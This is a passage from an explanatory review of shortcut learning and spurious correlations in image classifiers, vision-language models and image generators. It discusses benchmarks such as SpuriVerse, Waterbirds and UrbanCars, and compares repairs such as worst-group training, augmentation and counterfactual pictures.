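The scores for individual generators are harder to explain. Qwen-Image's pictures rarely expressed the concept adequately, yet the judge identified the right word for 91% of them, more than for any other generator. This could happen if the pictures contained the word itself, against the instructions. GPT-Image-2's pictures were adequate but repetitive, with rings and hearts for marriage and a flying bird for freedom. A bird is a good symbol of freedom, but a generator can learn to pair the two from captions, just as it learns to pair howling wolves with a moon.

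### No concept, or one for each task?

Links between whole prompts and whole pictures could not have produced the 168 new pictures, so each word must have had a stable effect that combined freely with the others, at least for drawing. This is hard to reconcile with one reading of the uneven results, that the models have no concepts, only links that training built for particular purposes. Still, if having a concept means being able to use it across tasks, Janus-Pro had no concept of a leamasifer.

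The other reading is that a model stores a concept separately for each task, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured representation. This explains how a model can use the same word correctly in every new picture but in hardly any answer. The weakness of this reading is that it can fit almost any pattern of successes and failures, because someone can divide the model's abilities into separate stores to match.

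A model that succeeds at one task and fails at another may still have a single, intact concept. People with optic aphasia can recognise an object they see but can't name it. Doctors don't infer that such a patient lacks the concept of a cup or has two separate ones, because the concept may be intact and the route from sight to speech damaged. Janus-Pro could likewise have a single representation of a triangle that it fails to use when answering in text, just as Park and colleagues' models had an ability to generate small blue circles that ordinary prompts didn't elicit.

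An intervention could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers would look for a direction in Janus-Pro's activations that turns its drawn leamasifers from triangles into squares, then check whether that direction is active while the model answers a question about the word. If it is active but does not affect the answer, the model has the concept but no connection from it to the answer. If it is inactive, and another direction controls what the model writes about triangles, then the model stores the concept separately for drawing and writing.

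An easier test, and the remedy Aerni and colleagues propose, is to have a model draw what it is asked about and then answer from its own picture. This requires the model to read the picture correctly. When Marcus asked GPT-4o about the mistakes in its drawing of the five characters, GPT-4o misread the drawing.

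## Do more data, larger models and repairs remove the false links?

If a classifier stops mistaking cows on beaches for camels once its training data contains enough beaches, the mistake probably came from gaps in the data. If removing one false link makes a model rely on another, the cause may be how models learn. Errors that fade would support the view that something hides the models' concepts, while the other two views would gain support if models kept switching from one misleading cue to another.

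Whether or not these changes remove the false links, the result wouldn't settle whether a model understands concepts. A classifier trained on cows in more places may have learned a separate rule for each place, in which case it will fail only in places its training photographs don't cover. If those places make up one in a thousand test photographs, the failures lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody will notice. Conversely, a model that switches from one cue to another may be responding sensibly to data in which both cues are good evidence.

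### More data and larger models

Large models trained on web images lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 when Chinese characters covered the middle of a photograph, though the characters still made them better at recognising cartons. For other cues, extra data had mixed effects. Li and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained only on ImageNet and the other, SWAG, trained first on 3.6 billion Instagram images. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions, which lack an object's usual texture, the ImageNet model lost 50.4 points of accuracy and SWAG lost 19.8. But when backgrounds came from photographs with other, randomly chosen labels instead of the same label as the object, SWAG lost 10.4 points and the ImageNet model lost 5.4.

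Only the last layer of this version of SWAG was new. When all of its layers were trained on ImageNet, the loss from backgrounds fell to 4.4 points, but the loss on renditions grew to 29.6. So how developers adapt a large model can matter as much as how much data they train it on.

### SpuriVerse

Vision-language models learn from so many images that nobody could list all the accidental cues in them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from mistakes. GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests incorrectly, and the researchers narrowed these down:

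1. GPT-4o judged which errors might come from an accidental cue, which left 1,717.
2. People checked those and kept 194.
3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without it. Stable Diffusion made ten pictures of each scene.
4. Three models answered the question for all 20 pictures. A case stayed in if the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

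The result, SpuriVerse, covers 124 types of correlation. For example, a model may say that somebody walking with ski poles is skiing. With only ten pictures per scene, some cases may have passed by luck. If the cue had no effect and each model guessed with an even chance of being right, at least one of the three would still show a 30-point drop in about 35% of cases. Since 64% of the cases passed, many of the correlations are probably real.

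Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, six of which appear here:

| Model | Original photographs | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
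| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original photographs was 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. This is weak evidence of how often models make such errors, because Yang and colleagues chose questions with a plausible wrong answer that GPT-4o had already given. The comparison between model sizes is more useful. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but no better when a misleading cue was present. It scored lower than the smaller model on the original photographs, but that could be chance, since there are only 124.

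All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how models from late 2026 would do. Researchers still treated the problem as open in 2026. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, the survey by Ye and colleagues, describes modern models as "known to be sensitive to spurious correlations", and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* proposed a new repair in August 2026. Cazzaniga's clock test showed that image generators have improved unevenly.

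### Learning to avoid shortcuts in general

Yang and colleagues also asked whether training on some false links helps with others. They fine-tuned two models on 70% of the correlation types and tested them on about 25 types that the models had not been trained on.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
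| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs with a cue | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with a cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

They conclude that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. If so, a repair doesn't have to target each false link separately, and that would be strong evidence against the view that models have only associations.

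But the models may simply have learned to avoid the obvious answer. Random guessing scores 40.7%, so about 63% of the questions have two possible answers, if the rest have four. A model that always rejected the obvious answer and guessed among the others would get all the two-answer questions right and a third of the four-answer ones, or about 75% in total. That is close to the 78% and 80% that the models scored after training on synthetic pictures. Such a model would also do worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, as both models did.

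This explanation doesn't fit Qwen's result, since Qwen gained ten points from the original photographs without doing worse on ordinary questions. A better test would include pictures where the cue matches the correct answer, such as people with ski poles who are skiing.

A warning in the prompt also helped. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its score on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only two points. Asking it to reason step by step without the warning raised its score on the original photographs to only 25.0%. The model evidently already had some of the information it needed to answer correctly.

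### Shortcuts inherited from an encoder

Developers often build a classifier by training a small classifier on an existing encoder's embeddings. If the encoder favours an accidental cue, every system built on it may do the same. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann and colleagues tested this on ImageNet's eight kinds of truck. A classifier built on CLIP correctly classified 85.0% of the original photographs, but only 80.5% after the researchers added a logo to each one. Classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained without text, lost at most 0.3 percentage points.

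Those two encoders had a different weakness, with photographs of fish that also showed people. With the labels rebalanced, accuracy on these photographs fell by 3.6 points with SimCLR and 7.5 with Barlow Twins. Both encoders learn by matching two random crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, so an encoder can match the crops by the person without learning much about the fish.

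Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from how encoders learn than from the data. The differences between the encoders support this, although CLIP also learned from different images than the other two.

Their medical example is harder to interpret. They used chest X-rays from two collections to train a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology. It reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes counted equally, but in one collection it wrongly reported COVID-19 for 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%). An analysis of the embeddings showed that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the writing on them. But the classifier's training data also contained a shortcut. In that collection 62% of the training X-rays were positive, and in the other none were, so a classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart with any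 encoder.

For the trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the encoder itself, CLIP, by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to writing. Accuracy on trucks with logos returned to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs didn't fall. Repairing the encoder helps every truck classifier built on it, but would presumably harm a system that has to read road signs.

Some inherited cues are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the traces that camera metadata leaves in encoders' embeddings. Such a trace could become a shortcut if, for example, one hospital's camera took most of the pictures of a disease.

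### Balancing the groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which depends mostly on the pictures where object and context match. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever combination of object and context has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $g$ is a group, such as waterbirds on land, $P_g$ is the distribution of its pictures, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version that works in four steps:

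1. Label every training picture with its group.
2. Compute the loss separately for each group.
3. Give more weight to the groups with higher losses.
4. Update the network on the weighted losses, and repeat from step 2.

In Waterbirds, the method gives birds on the "wrong" background more and more weight in the loss until the network learns to classify them. But once the network has memorised those training images, every group's loss is close to zero and the method has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large network weights and stopped training early.

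They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant. This gives priority to small groups, where a network usually does worse on new pictures. In Waterbirds, the added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

A simpler method discards pictures until all groups are the same size. In Waterbirds that would leave 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

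### Changing the pictures

Augmentation is meant to break a false link by altering training pictures. To counter the carton watermark, Li and colleagues laid watermarks over random photographs, so that writing no longer indicated a carton, and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50. Before retraining, adding a watermark to the test photographs raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points; afterwards, it raised accuracy by 14. They also tried repainting the training pictures in other styles to make the network rely less on texture, but this increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36. They conclude that fixing one shortcut made another worse, but with 50 carton photographs, the six-point increase amounts to only three pictures.

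Augmentation works only if somebody knows the cue and has a way to alter it. A generator can help to find cues that nobody has named. Delzer and Bender describe a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, here for a classifier that recognises smiles:

1. A diffusion model takes a picture of an unsmiling face and changes it as little as possible, until the classifier's answer becomes "smiling".
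2. An expert, or a model standing in for one, judges whether the face now smiles.
3. If it doesn't, the change must have affected an accidental cue, such as a watermark. The altered picture joins the training set, labelled "not smiling".
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

The altered pictures tend to belong to the rarest groups, because those are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The method can work even when the training data contains no exceptions to the false link, which makes balancing impossible. Its weak point is the generator, which may have false links of its own. If the generator can't lighten a person's hair without also changing the face, training on its pictures won't help a classifier separate the two.

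### UrbanCars

Waterbirds was built with one accidental cue, but real photographs usually have several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test repairs on two cues at once. Each picture shows a car pasted onto the centre of a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is also either urban (an alley or crosswalk) or country (a forest or field road), and so is the object (a fire hydrant or stop sign for urban, a cow or horse for country).

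In the training set, each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on pictures weighted as in the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was wrong for the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object was wrong, and 69.2 points lower when both were, which left it at about 28%, far worse than guessing. The log-odds argument explains why the drop is so much larger when both are wrong. When only one cue is wrong, the two cancel out and the classification depends on the car. When both are wrong, each adds 2.94 to the log-odds against the right answer, so the evidence from the car would have to be stronger than 360 to 1 to outweigh them.

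Li and colleagues then applied repairs that use group labels, giving them labels for both cues or only one:

| Training method | Cues with labels | Accuracy, usual mix | Change, wrong background | Change, wrong object | Change, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Worst-group | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Worst-group | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
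| Worst-group | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Equal groups by discarding | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Equal groups by discarding | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Equal groups by discarding | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Removing reliance on one cue increased reliance on the other every time. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. It may happen because 95% of the cars on the wrong background still have the right object beside them, so giving these pictures more weight rewards a network for using the object almost as much as for using the car.

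The gain still outweighed the loss, though. With labels for the background alone, worst-group training raised accuracy on pictures where both cues were wrong from about 28% to about 40%. With labels for both cues, the network relied much more on the car. The pictures therefore contained information about the cars that the network could learn with suitable training. That is hard to explain if networks can learn only associations with the surroundings, but it doesn't show that the ordinary network already represented the cars well, because these methods retrained all of its layers.

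Some repairs try to avoid using labels by treating the mistakes of a briefly trained network as the exceptions to the false link. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when this training stopped. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, and after two passes it relied on the background and the object about equally. With Just Train Twice, one such method, stopping after one pass cut the loss from a wrong background to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a wrong object to 13.3. Stopping after two passes gave losses of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

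The penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation did better, even though it uses no information about the cues. It reduced the loss from a wrong object to 3.6 points and the loss when both were wrong to 36.1, while the loss from a wrong background stayed at 15.0. These results fit their theory of gradient starvation.

Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation, and another small classifier sets how much each layer counts for a given picture. The losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

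### Which repairs hold up

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under difficult conditions. In eight of their nine tests, a network trained on 800 pictures, with only eight in each rare group. The ninth used 1,205 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size is an accidental cue to their stage of growth. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three of the repairs in five of the tests, using correct group labels where a repair needs them.

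| Task (accidental cue) | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Worst-group training | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue (colour cast of the hospital's images) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

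Counterfactual pictures gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests, but lowered the worst group's accuracy in the cancer test shown here. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because only an expert can judge whether an altered tissue picture looks right.

The comparison favours the counterfactual method in some ways. Bender helped to devise the method, and its judge provides correct answers about new pictures, which the other methods don't get. The two older repairs started from networks that had usually memorised the few exceptions. Last-layer retraining reused those pictures, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend new ones. With 93 follicle pictures per group instead of eight, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. The older methods therefore seem to work well when there are enough exceptions to learn from.

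Choosing the best version of a repair is hard when exceptions are rare. In most of the tests, the validation set had only two pictures from each rare group. A classifier that classifies half of a rare group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both pictures right, and among 20 such classifiers there is a 99.7% chance that at least one does. This problem particularly affected a repair that penalises a network for reacting to the cue. The repair came second overall, but small changes to its settings could alter the result drastically.

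*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), a benchmark on medical images, found smaller gains. When the researchers reversed the usual link between the accidental cue and the diagnosis, the two best repairs improved on ordinary training by about 10%, and the others by 3% to 9%.

### What a repair has to know in advance

Worst-group training needs a group label for every training picture, which Ye and colleagues call a "strong assumption" in their 2024 survey. Suppressing the cue inside a network takes far fewer labels. Ahsan and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.3% using 50 labelled pictures of harmless skin lesions, half of them with a coloured patch. They needed no labelled pictures of malignant lesions, but they had to know about the patches. The same limit applies to image generators, since the text encoder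 that Struppek and colleagues retrained ignores only the letters they chose.

Delzer and Bender tested whether software could supply the missing labels, using a tool that groups pictures by the regions that influenced the classifier. It worked well for background brightness but gave no usable labels in four of the nine tests. In one test, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to a rare group belonged there. Sometimes it found a different cue from the one the researchers had planted. It sorted some of the tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and the portraits by background colour instead of gender.
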